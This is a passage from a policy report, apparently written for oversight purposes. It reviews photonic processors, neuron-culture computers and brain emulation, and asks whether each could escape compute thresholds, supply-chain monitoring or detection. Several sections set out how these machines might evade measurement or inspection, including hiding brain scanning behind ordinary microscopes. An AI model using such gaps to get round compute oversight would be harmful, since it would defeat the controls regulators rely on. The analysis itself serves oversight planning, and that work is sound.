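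| Xidian | 272 trainable parameters | Analog weights, spikes | Balancing a pole, swinging up a pendulum | In software and on the chips | Software results; a GPU at about 1 trillion operations per second per watt |

Lightmatter's processor is the most general of these. It ran existing networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT, without retraining. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of ResNet, with about 11 million parameters, kept 97.8% of its digital accuracy on a standard set of small images. The processor gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor, so the analog circuits handle only a narrow range, and amplifies the result before it reaches a converter, so small differences are not lost.

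Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* adds that the processor could write Shakespeare-like text and classify film reviews. BERT, a language model from 2018, has only 340 million parameters even in its large version. For export-control purposes, the processor's total processing performance is 65.5 × 16, or about 1,050, a fifteenth of an H100's. A full rack of 64 would equal about four H100s.

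PACE was built to solve a different kind of problem quickly. In an Ising problem, the goal is to find the best combination of many yes-or-no choices that affect one another. PACE represents 64 choices as lights that are on or off, passes them through the array, compares each sum with a threshold, and feeds the new pattern back in until it settles. Each pass takes about 3 nanoseconds. Added noise helps the machine escape poor solutions.

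Dumé reports that PACE solved one such problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems. That ratio implies the GPU took 2.5 microseconds, about as long as a GPU needs just to start a task. PACE performs 4,096 multiplications every 3 nanoseconds, only about 0.3% of an H100's throughput, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on work that keeps a GPU busy. The measurements are sound. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) quotes a reviewer who praised the company for testing the complete system when others extrapolate from small demonstrations.

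Microsoft's machine sends signals round a loop in about 20 nanoseconds, using optics for multiplication and analog electronics for the nonlinear step. It suits "equilibrium" networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly until the answer stops changing. Each pass pulls the signal back towards the answer, which reduces the effect of noise. The signal also stays analog between passes, so the machine doesn't need a converter there. The machine classified test images the same way as the digital simulation 99.8% of the time. However, the images first went through a digital layer with 12,544 weights, 49 times the 256 held in the optics. Kalinin and colleagues raised the optical total to 4,096 by running 16 small networks in turn.

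They project that a version with 100 million weights would perform 400,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 800 watts, making it more than 100 times as efficient as the latest GPUs. The export-control formula would rate this machine as equivalent to about 200 H100s, which would draw about 260 kilowatts with their servers. A single machine would therefore have twelve times the computing power that MIRI would allow in an unmonitored cluster. Inspectors could easily calculate its rating, but they would have trouble finding one machine that uses so little power.

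That projection assumes about 390,000 times as many weights as the optics hold now, in modules smaller than anyone has yet made. The machine would also be good only at running networks that fit its panels, because the panels' weights change far more slowly than light passes through them. It would therefore be useful mainly for running a copied model.

The largest claim from an experiment with actual hardware is for LightGen. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* that its measured speed and energy efficiency were each more than 100 times those of state-of-the-art electronic chips, counting the whole process from input to output. Zhang presented this in a newspaper article as a victory over Nvidia's leading AI hardware. Image generation suits optical hardware because the output is itself a pattern of light.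 A photonic neuron is not equivalent to a parameter in a language model, and the result is no evidence that LightGen could write a program or plan an experiment.

*Optical generative models* takes a less radical approach to the same task. A small digital network turns random noise into a pattern, and light passing through that pattern forms a new picture.

Xidian's system does both the linear and nonlinear steps in light. One chip is a 16 × 16 interferometer mesh, and the other is an array of lasers that emit a pulse only when enough light reaches them. Optica's *Photonic chips advance real-time learning in spiking neural systems* (2026) reports 1.39 trillion operations per second per watt for the linear steps and 0.99 trillion for the nonlinear ones, and calls this "GPU-class". This efficiency matches the H100's 16-bit figure but is less than a third of the 8-bit figure that Kalinin and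 colleagues give for newer GPUs. The chips' main advantage is their short delay, since a calculation takes 320 trillionths of a second. That might benefit a robot, but the system has only 272 parameters, hundreds of millions of times fewer than a large language model.

### Training with light

Nearly all of these machines run networks trained on a digital computer. Researchers usually simulate the optics, adjust the simulated weights by backpropagation, and copy them to the hardware. *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* points out that a simulation never captures every misalignment and flaw in the real device, and proposes training on the device itself. A learning algorithm tries different settings, measures the output light, and favours the settings that bring it closer to the target. This method needs no model of the optics,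 but it needs many trials, and the algorithm still runs on an ordinary computer.

Backpropagation on optical hardware would face the same problems as on memory crossbars, such as weight changes too small for the hardware to make. It would also require nonlinear steps, which are hard to perform with light. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have addressed this second problem by building a chip that performs nonlinear functions in light. One of them, Liang Feng, told Penn Engineering that such functions are critical for training deep networks.

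*120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a core with just two modulators that can update its weights 60 billion times a second. The core was trained on the device itself to classify and group images of 112 × 112 pixels. At 120 billion operations per second, it would need about 2,600 years to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which MIRI's treaty would begin monitoring.

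Xidian's researchers trained their network in software, continued training it on the chips, and then made final adjustments in software to allow for differences between chips. The hardware's decisions were 1.5% less accurate than the software's on the pole task and 2% less accurate on the pendulum task. The experiment shows that an optical chip can do part of the training, but the digital computer could easily have done all of it for a network of this size.

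### How soon it could matter

A researcher who helped develop a method for computing with light as it passes through an optical system thinks the method could reach major AI platforms within three to five years, according to Live Science's *Scientists say they've eliminated a major AI bottleneck*. Huaiyu Meng, Lightelligence's chief technology officer, believes that hybrid optical and electronic computing will soon be mainstream.

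Zou Weiwen is more guarded, although he directs a Shanghai optical computing laboratory that opened in June 2026 as a joint project with Lightelligence. According to The Next Web's *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (2026), he called the technology an important route to more computing power but said it faces "fundamental scientific challenges" and lacks mature software and algorithms. Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* reports his view that these problems keep the hardware from reaching its theoretical performance. Because Zou has reason to promote the field, his caution is more persuasive than a forecast from a company selling the chips. Lightmatter has made a similar judgement. It built the most capable optical processor of the five, but it says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and it has committed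 itself to links.

The newest optical product is designed to work alongside GPUs. In November 2026 the German company Q.ANT ran a language model on an AMD GPU and an optical co-processor, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. In place of an attention layer, the co-processor performed Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. Q.ANT plans to sell commercial systems in the second half of 2027. Buyers would still need GPUs, which come from the supply chain that regulators watch.

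Fourier transforms complicate measurement because light performs the whole transform in a single pass. For 1,024 numbers, the textbook calculation takes about a million multiplications, but the shortcut digital computers use takes about 5,000. A regulator's rating of the same optical part could therefore differ by a factor of 200, depending on which method it counted.

Lightelligence released PACE, with its 64 × 64 optical array, in 2021 and a card with a 128 × 128 array in 2025, so the number of weights per array doubled about every two years. At that pace, a single array would reach a billion weights in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because two products are too few to establish a trend. A company could reach a billion weights much sooner by connecting many arrays, as GPU clusters connect GPUs, but it would have to buy or make tens of thousands of them.

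## Computing with living neurons

Biological computing uses living cells instead of transistors or light. The cells are usually neurons, which researchers grow from stem cells and keep alive on a chip covered with electrodes. Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida got 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated F-22 fighter, according to Buntz's *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026). Recent experiments use human neurons and are better controlled, but a very small computer program could still do most of the tasks.

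### How neurons connect to a computer

Laboratories make human neurons by taking a little blood or skin, turning some of the cells into stem cells, and growing neurons from those. Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of the Australian company Cortical Labs, calls the supply indefinite in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. The neurons can grow as a flat culture or as an organoid, a ball of brain-like tissue smaller than a peppercorn.

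Electrodes send small pulses into the tissue and detect the spikes that the neurons fire. An encoder program turns the state of a task into pulses, and a decoder turns the spikes into an action. A third program sends feedback pulses that depend on how the action turned out. Nobody can apply backpropagation to living tissue, so researchers rely on the neurons' tendency to change their connections in response to activity.

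Feedback can also be chemical. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions neurotransmitters as an option and cites work on the Neuroplatform, through which the Swiss company FinalSpark gives researchers remote access to organoids.

### DishBrain and Pong

In the best-known experiment, DishBrain, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures of neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Each chip held about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells. Eight electrodes sent the cells pulses that encoded the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

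After a hit, all the electrodes pulsed together in a brief, regular pattern. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of random pulses and the ball restarted in a random direction. The design is based on a theory that neural systems act to make their input more predictable, so the cultures should come to avoid misses.

The team compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the next 15, over 399 sessions. Rallies grew longer with both mouse and human neurons. They did not grow longer with kidney cells, which do not fire, on chips without cells, in cultures that received no information about the ball, or when random noise moved the paddle. The reported statistics imply that the average gain was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the gain between sessions for mouse cells, and 0.9 times for human cells.

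Those are respectable effects, but the 138 sessions with human neurons came from only 11 cultures, so they were not independent tests. The human cultures also started worse than the cell-free chips, so part of their gain only made up that difference, though they still finished ahead of every control group.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved during a session only if they received the regular and random pulses. Receiving the ball's position without feedback was not enough.

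### The dispute over learning

In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers objected to the paper's claim of "sentience". Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had defined the word in a narrow technical sense. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions". They also acknowledged that their introduction had left out some earlier work. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2022 accepted that the neurons changed their responses, but called these simple circuit responses and not "SciFi style intelligence in a dish".

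Much of this disagreement is about words. If learning means that feedback changes behaviour in a way that improves performance, the controls are good evidence that the cultures learned. Why they learned is less certain. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the regular pulses after a hit may simply have stabilised the connections, which would not require any drive towards predictability. The improvement didn't reliably last from one session to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time. For oversight, this matters more than whether the cultures are called sentient, because a system that doesn't retain what it learns cannot build up a dangerous skill.

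### Organoids and trained software

Brainoware, which Feng Guo's group at Indiana University Bloomington described in 2023, gives software a larger role. It uses an organoid as a "reservoir", a complicated system that turns each input into a distinctive pattern of activity. Guo explains that silicon hardware handles the input and output, and the output layer learns to interpret the organoid's response. Many physical systems can serve as reservoirs, including nonliving ones.

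The group converted 240 recordings of eight speakers into pulses and used the system to identify who was speaking. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* reports 78% accuracy, while guessing would give 12.5%. Another review, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, reports about 51% before training, so more than half of the advantage over guessing was present before training. In a second task, predicting a chaotic equation, the system scored 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Both tasks used standard regression, a simple statistical method, to decode the organoid's activity.

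UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. If an organoid's recent attempts were no better than its earlier ones, a reinforcement-learning program chose which neurons to stimulate. Organoids trained this way met the team's standard for success 46% of the time, compared with 4.5% for those that received random training. Both groups received stimulation, so the difference came from the choice of signals. But the organoids relied on software for that choice, and their improvement disappeared after 45 minutes of rest.

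### The CL1 and its demonstrations

Cortical Labs now sells a self-contained unit called the CL1 for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). The unit can keep about 800,000 neurons alive for up to six months, though most demonstrations use about 200,000.

In early 2026 the company showed a CL1 playing the shooting game Doom. It played clumsily and died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had combined the neurons with a standard learning algorithm. Scientific American reports that the combination did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the neurons contributed. But the learning algorithm, the network that encoded the screen and the reward system all ran on ordinary chips, and R&D World considers it unproven that the neurons can contribute to the play.

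Cole had warned that the decoder might learn to play by itself. To test this, Buntz ran the software 451 times on an H100 without any living neurons. The player passed a modest score in 27% of episodes with the simulated neural signal intact, 7% with random noise in its place, and 8% with no signal. Buntz concludes that the decoder needs a structured signal. The signal doesn't have to come from living cells, since the simulated one also improved play.

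Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, ran a much better test on a simpler game. A simulated animal looked for food on a 6 × 6 grid. A sensor indicated whether the smell was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind, and the culture's activity determined whether the animal turned left, turned right or moved forward. The encoder and decoder stayed fixed during each trial, so any learning had to happen in the neurons.

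The team tried 1,296 stimulation settings on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. With the best 1% of settings, the share of correct choices rose from 39% to 53% over five short episodes (chance was 33%). Chips without cells stayed near 10%. When the team replayed the recordings with the decoder's regions shuffled, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Picking the best settings after the fact exaggerates the gain, which was only from 35% to 42% for the top 10%. This stage also used just five cultures. However, the team reports that the chosen settings produced learning again in different cultures. This is the strongest evidence so far that living neurons can learn a task without help from adaptive software.

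The cultures scored 25% higher than a small artificial network given the same number of attempts, and the network needed at least four times as many to catch up. Learning from few attempts is useful when each one is expensive, as with a real robot. But the cultures were slow. Each choice took two to four seconds, followed by feedback lasting twice as long, and a digital program could play thousands of simulated games in that time.

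Later demonstrations are larger, but less detail has been published about them. In October 2026, Cortical Labs linked 15 CL1s into a system called HIVE and reported better performance and resilience on learning tasks, according to *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026). *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that the company has also used human neurons to control a robot dog.

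### Why cultures are hard to scale

Unlike a living brain, an organoid generally has no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients must soak in from outside. Doubling an organoid's diameter gives it eight times as many cells to feed but only four times as much surface to feed them through, so cells at the centre starve if the organoid grows too large. Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, think that work on artificial blood vessels may help, but say it is at an early stage. Flat cultures avoid the problem by staying thin, but this also limits how richly their neurons can connect.

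The electrodes are a tighter limit at present. In the food-finding game, there were 60 electrodes for up to 200,000 neurons, or one for every 3,300. Flat electrodes under an organoid reach only the neurons near its surface. A language model picks each word from a list of perhaps 50,000, and a culture would need at least ten three-way choices to do the same. At two to four seconds per choice, even a culture that never made a mistake would need 20 to 40 seconds per word.

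Cultures also take a long time to prepare and do not last. The human neurons for the CL1 experiments took about 90 days to mature, and a unit can keep them alive for six months. Cultures prepared the same way also differ. In DishBrain, those with unevenly distributed activity never did better than the controls.

The most important obstacle to using neuron cultures for AI is that nobody can copy what a culture has learned. Laboratories can freeze young neurons and thaw them later, and good stimulation settings work on more than one culture, but each culture has to learn the task separately. By contrast, a company can copy a trained digital model thousands of times in an afternoon. Reading out a culture's connections well enough to recreate it in software would be a small version of brain emulation.

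### Neuron counts

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The table is based on an assumed 200,000 neurons in each CL1. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) describes the installations in Singapore and Melbourne.

| System | Neurons | Number needed to reach 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One CL1 | 200,000 | 430,000 |
| One DishBrain chip | About 1 million cells | 86,000 |
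| Singapore rack of 20 CL1s | 4 million | 21,500 |
| Melbourne facility with 120 CL1s | 24 million | About 3,600 |

IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the Singapore rack has 16 million neurons, the number 20 units would hold at full capacity. Estimates for organoids vary even more. Nestor and Wilson estimate 100,000 to 200,000 neurons per organoid, while UC Santa Cruz says one can contain several million.

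These comparisons are rough because abilities depend on how neurons are connected as well as how many there are. A CL1 has more neurons than a fruit fly, which can fly, find food and court a mate, but Kagan says his company's system is not even as complex as an insect. A fly's brain has specialised regions, and its senses and muscles supply far more information than 60 electrodes can. Neurons in separate CL1s have no living connections to one another, so a rack of 20 is closer to 20 small cultures than to one large one.

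These machines are much less energy-efficient than the human brain. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 22.7 watts per CL1, about what a whole brain uses. Most of that power goes to keeping the cells alive and communicating with them. Matching the brain's neuron count with CL1s would take about 10 megawatts and $15 billion.

### Existing oversight of neural tissue

Laboratories that grow neurons already answer to ethics and safety rules. For DishBrain, an animal ethics committee approved the use of mouse embryos, and a material transfer agreement, a contract between the institutions, covered the human stem cells. The team also followed Australia's national code for research involving humans. It made some neurons with modified viruses, which laboratories normally handle under biosafety rules. These reviews cover donors, animals and safe handling, but not what a culture can compute. A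 programmer who rents a culture over the internet never touches the cells, and it is unclear which committee, if any, would review the task.

Concern about the tissue's moral status could bring closer scrutiny. David Haussler, a leader of the pole-balancing project, said that replacing computers with lab-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human. Nestor and Wilson worry that exaggerated talk of organoid intelligence will lead to premature restrictions on medical research.

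### What would make neurons a concern

On present evidence, living neurons add essentially nothing to dangerous AI capabilities. They cannot run a stolen AI model, because there is no way to load its parameters into them. Researchers have trained them to play simple games, control robots and a simulated aircraft, and classify or predict a few signals, usually with much help from software. None of these tasks is close to automating AI research or helping to plan an attack.

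Computers made from living neurons would be awkward to regulate if they did work. The cells do not come from a chip foundry, and one unit uses less power than a laptop charger. Zhou and colleagues argue that FLOP cannot measure a culture, because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic and nobody fully understands how they compute. A capable culture would therefore create a measurement gap in oversight, and a small one would also create supply and detection gaps.

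The result to watch for is steady improvement on a demanding task as researchers add neurons, with the encoder and decoder fixed and cell-free chips as a control. HIVE links 15 units, which is a step in that direction but too few to establish a trend. The skill would also have to last for months instead of minutes. If researchers could then transfer it to fresh cultures without retraining them, living neurons would become a serious concern for a long-lived oversight regime, because stem cells can multiply without a chip factory.

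## Brain emulation

A neuron culture cannot pass on what it has learned, because nobody can copy the culture. Brain emulation would remove that obstacle. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and build a program that reproduces how the brain works, and therefore how it behaves. They have not yet fully emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

### What counts as an emulation

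*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

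Brain-inspired AI differs from brain emulation. A spiking network, for example, imitates neurons in a few ways but gets its connections from training. Some very large brain models are not emulations either. The Digital Twin Brain project ran 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a person has, on 14,012 GPUs. Its developers set the connections from medical scans in which each point covers about two million neurons, so the model statistically resembles a human brain but doesn't contain any person's memories.

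Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish levels of success in brain emulation. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn like a human, but not like any particular person. An "individual" emulation would keep most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. Individual emulation matters more for oversight because an expert's knowledge depends on the details of that expert's brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders would need an inventory of the brain's parts and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, but little understanding of how the brain produces thought. If so, engineers could copy the brain's way of learning without discovering what it is. The argument depends on "scale separation", meaning that below some level the details stop mattering. For example, software that imitates an old computer can ignore the currents in its transistors because only the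 logic affects the result. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

### From a preserved brain to a running program

Technicians first pump chemicals through the brain to preserve its structure, then remove it and cut it up, so the original does not survive.

Imaging has to resolve axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, which can be as thin as 50 nanometres. That takes image points, or voxels, 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Electron microscopes can do this on slices tens of nanometres thick, but they show little about which molecules are present. Expansion microscopy embeds the tissue in a gel that swells in water. Once the tissue is about 16 times as wide, an ordinary light microscope can pick out synapses and labelled proteins.

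Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. A one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick, and a single mistake can attach it to the wrong cell. People therefore proofread the result, which took about 19 minutes per neuron for the fruit fly.

The least developed step is working out how each cell and synapse behaves. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly they respond. Recordings from living animals help, but no team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. In a human brain, researchers would have to infer nearly all of this behavior from structure and molecules, and they do not yet know how. Even in the worm, measured signals often differ from predictions based on the wiring, partly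 because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

The finished program updates the neurons and synapses many times per simulated second and exchanges signals with a real or virtual body. A real brain never responds identically twice, so an emulation cannot be validated by requiring an exact match. Sandberg and Bostrom would accept errors smaller than this natural variation. In one current benchmark, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from a young zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons.

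### How the level of detail changes the computing bill

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail and estimate the computing power a human brain emulation would need at most of them. At level 5, they assume 10^15 small compartments of cells, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, and 10,000 steps per second, which gives 10^22 FLOP/s. The last column below converts their figures into H100s at 40% utilisation.

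| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | H100s for real-time arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 25 million |
| 6 | Also small molecules involved in metabolism | 10^25 | 1 million | 25 billion |
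| 9 | Also proteins and where they are in the cell | 10^30 | 1 billion | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^28 |

The estimates in the table span 28 orders of magnitude. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected emulation to require a level of detail between levels 4 and 6, a range that still spans a factor of ten million in compute. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is much lower than most of these figures because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own method, even if that method is inefficient on a chip.

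Memory makes level 4 harder than the amount of arithmetic alone would imply. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 8,000 terabytes would take 100,000 of them. Each can read its whole memory only about 40 times a second, while a level 4 program takes 1,000 steps per simulated second. A program that read everything at every step would therefore run about 25 times slower than a real brain. The Digital Twin Brain, which had far fewer synapses, ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Programmers could avoid most of these reads by reading a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Human neurons typically fire no more than about four times a second at rest, so memory speed would then allow the program to run about ten times faster than real time, provided the links between chips were fast enough.

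Zanichelli and colleagues also expect memory and links to be the main obstacles. They estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster close in scale to xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 H100s. The estimate leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories.

### From the worm to the mouse

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | A leading model |
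|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several animals | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | About 3,000 neurons that control eye position |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Nearly the whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 230,000 neurons with inferred wiring |
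| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | 86 billion neurons with statistical wiring |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, and still cannot reproduce its full behaviour. Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the fly's connectome, adjusting only one number, the overall strength of synapses. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. These mostly concerned feeding and grooming, two well-studied behaviours, and the model's neurons were silent until stimulated, unlike real ones. The result is still strong evidence that wiring alone can explain a good deal.

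*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, through which the brain controls the legs and wings.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had checked just over 1,700 of its axons. The data from the human sample filled 1.4 petabytes, and the first release included 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000.

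The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a similar 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse, of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Newer AI tools may cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, which would put a mouse brain below $1 billion.

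Scanning speed is the next limit. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10^17 voxels. One of the fastest electron microscopes, with 91 beams, records about 200 million voxels a second in continuous use, so twenty such microscopes would need four years to scan the whole brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one in the same time would require 48,000 microscopes.

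According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully emulate brains with under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expects a human emulation to take a few decades. In Sandberg and Bostrom's more optimistic forecast, $1 million would buy enough processing power for level 4 emulation by 2019. At MIRI's 2025 price, $1 million buys 32 H100s, which even at peak speed provide only about a thirtieth of the processing power needed.

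### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body. According to Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly.

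Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of fly vision and an existing virtual body. Real flies have over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The team used only a few of these and set by hand how strongly each affected the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. Eon describes the visual signals as somewhat "decorative" because they barely influenced behaviour. The virtual fly could not learn, and the model largely left out internal states such as hunger.

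Critics objected to the word "upload", with titles such as *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* and *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. Carboncopies called for clear definitions and tests of success. The critics are right by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, since nobody showed that the program kept anything a particular fly had learned. Eon says the work does not prove that structure is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour. It also wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is hard to believe because imaging one would occupy twenty of the fastest microscopes for four years.

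### Capability without a training run

A human brain emulation would probably run on ordinary accelerators, since researchers in the field have been moving from specialised supercomputers to GPUs. It therefore need not open a supply gap. Neuromorphic machines are an alternative, but Intel's Hala Point holds only 128 billion synapses, while the human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion, nearly 1,300 times as many.

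Measured training compute could leave out almost all the computation that produced an emulated brain's skills. An emulated chemist would have learned chemistry at school and at work, in a living brain rather than a training run. By the earlier estimate, a brain performs the equivalent of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP by age thirty, none of it on a regulated chip. Depending on how a rule defines training, the developer might report almost no training compute for a system with expert skills.

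Some computation would still be detectable. Tracing neurons in the human sample took thousands of Google's TPUs, though this produced a wiring diagram, not a trained mind. Developers might also have to fit the model to recorded activity. Shiu's team fitted one number, while a human emulation might need billions. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably estimate how much computation fitting would take. At level 4, running the emulation for twelve simulated days takes 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. If fitting required many such runs and the law counted it as training, a compute threshold could cover it.

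A limit on cluster size works better because it applies whatever the chips are doing. The sixteen H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could hold less than a thousandth of a level 4 emulation in memory. Even if the rest were stored elsewhere and supplied fast enough, the sixteen chips would need about five months to simulate one day. A level 3 emulation would fill the memory of about 600 H100s. Emulation is therefore a much more serious problem for the EU's threshold than for a treaty that also controls large clusters.

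### One emulation and many copies

A single human emulation running at normal speed would do as much thinking as one person. With a screen and keyboard, it could write software, read papers or plan an experiment, but it would need a robot or an assistant to carry out the experiment. It would begin with only the scanned person's knowledge. If its synapses could not change, it would be like someone with severe amnesia and of little use on a project lasting months. An emulated virologist might help someone plan an attack, as a living virologist might.

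Training an expert takes decades, but copying an 8,000-terabyte emulation of one over a link of 100 gigabits per second would take about a week. A secret project that needs a thousand specialists must recruit them all and trust each one not to talk, whereas with emulation it would need only one willing person or one stolen scan. A thousand copies running at ten times normal speed would provide 10,000 years of an expert's time every year, which could be enough to automate AI research.

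Hardware would limit this at first. At level 4, each copy would need 100,000 H100s if all its data stayed in their memory. These would cost about $3 billion at MIRI's price and draw 130 megawatts. A thousand copies would need 100 million chips, and no government could overlook a project of that size. The limit would weaken as memory became cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes about 14 years. Better models of neurons could also reduce the memory needed.

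Copying emulations could also be beneficial. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines using emulations to provide more trusted human thinking while AI systems become superintelligent. A government that took this idea seriously might want to license emulations rather than ban them, and would then need to know how many copies were running.

### Would anyone notice?

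Scanning a human brain with current methods would be hard to hide. Only a handful of facilities own several of the fastest electron microscopes, which can cost up to $10 million each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and that a human project would need facilities as large as chip factories. The images would fill at least 2 billion terabytes, or about 16 million terabytes with the best published compression. Someone would also have to preserve a human brain very well around the time of death, probably with medical staff present. Researchers would almost certainly emulate a fish and a mouse first, and researchers in this field usually publish their results.

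Light microscopy could weaken this argument. In 2025 a team used tissue expansion and a standard microscope to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace its wiring. At that speed, imaging a human brain in four years would take more than 200,000 such microscopes. But another design, which costs $175,000 to $250,000, records voxels more than 50 times as fast at a coarser resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with the finer resolution, about 4,000 microscopes could image a human brain in the same time, for roughly $1 billion. Hospitals and universities buy similar equipment for ordinary research, so an inspector who found it would learn little about its purpose. AI tools that trace neurons and proofread the tracings would also reduce the number of specialists whose work might attract attention.

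All these signs also disappear once someone has made a working human emulation, because anyone who obtained a copy would need only storage and a large enough cluster to run it, not a microscope, brain tissue or neuroscientists.

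## What these machines need in factories, materials and power

An emulated brain would run on ordinary accelerators, so regulators could track its hardware as they track any other AI cluster. The other technologies might not need the same suppliers. In optical and resistive-memory chips, the parts that do the unusual computing can be made without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. But a complete machine also needs digital chips, memory, packaging to join the parts and, in an optical computer, lasers.

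### The supply chain of each technology

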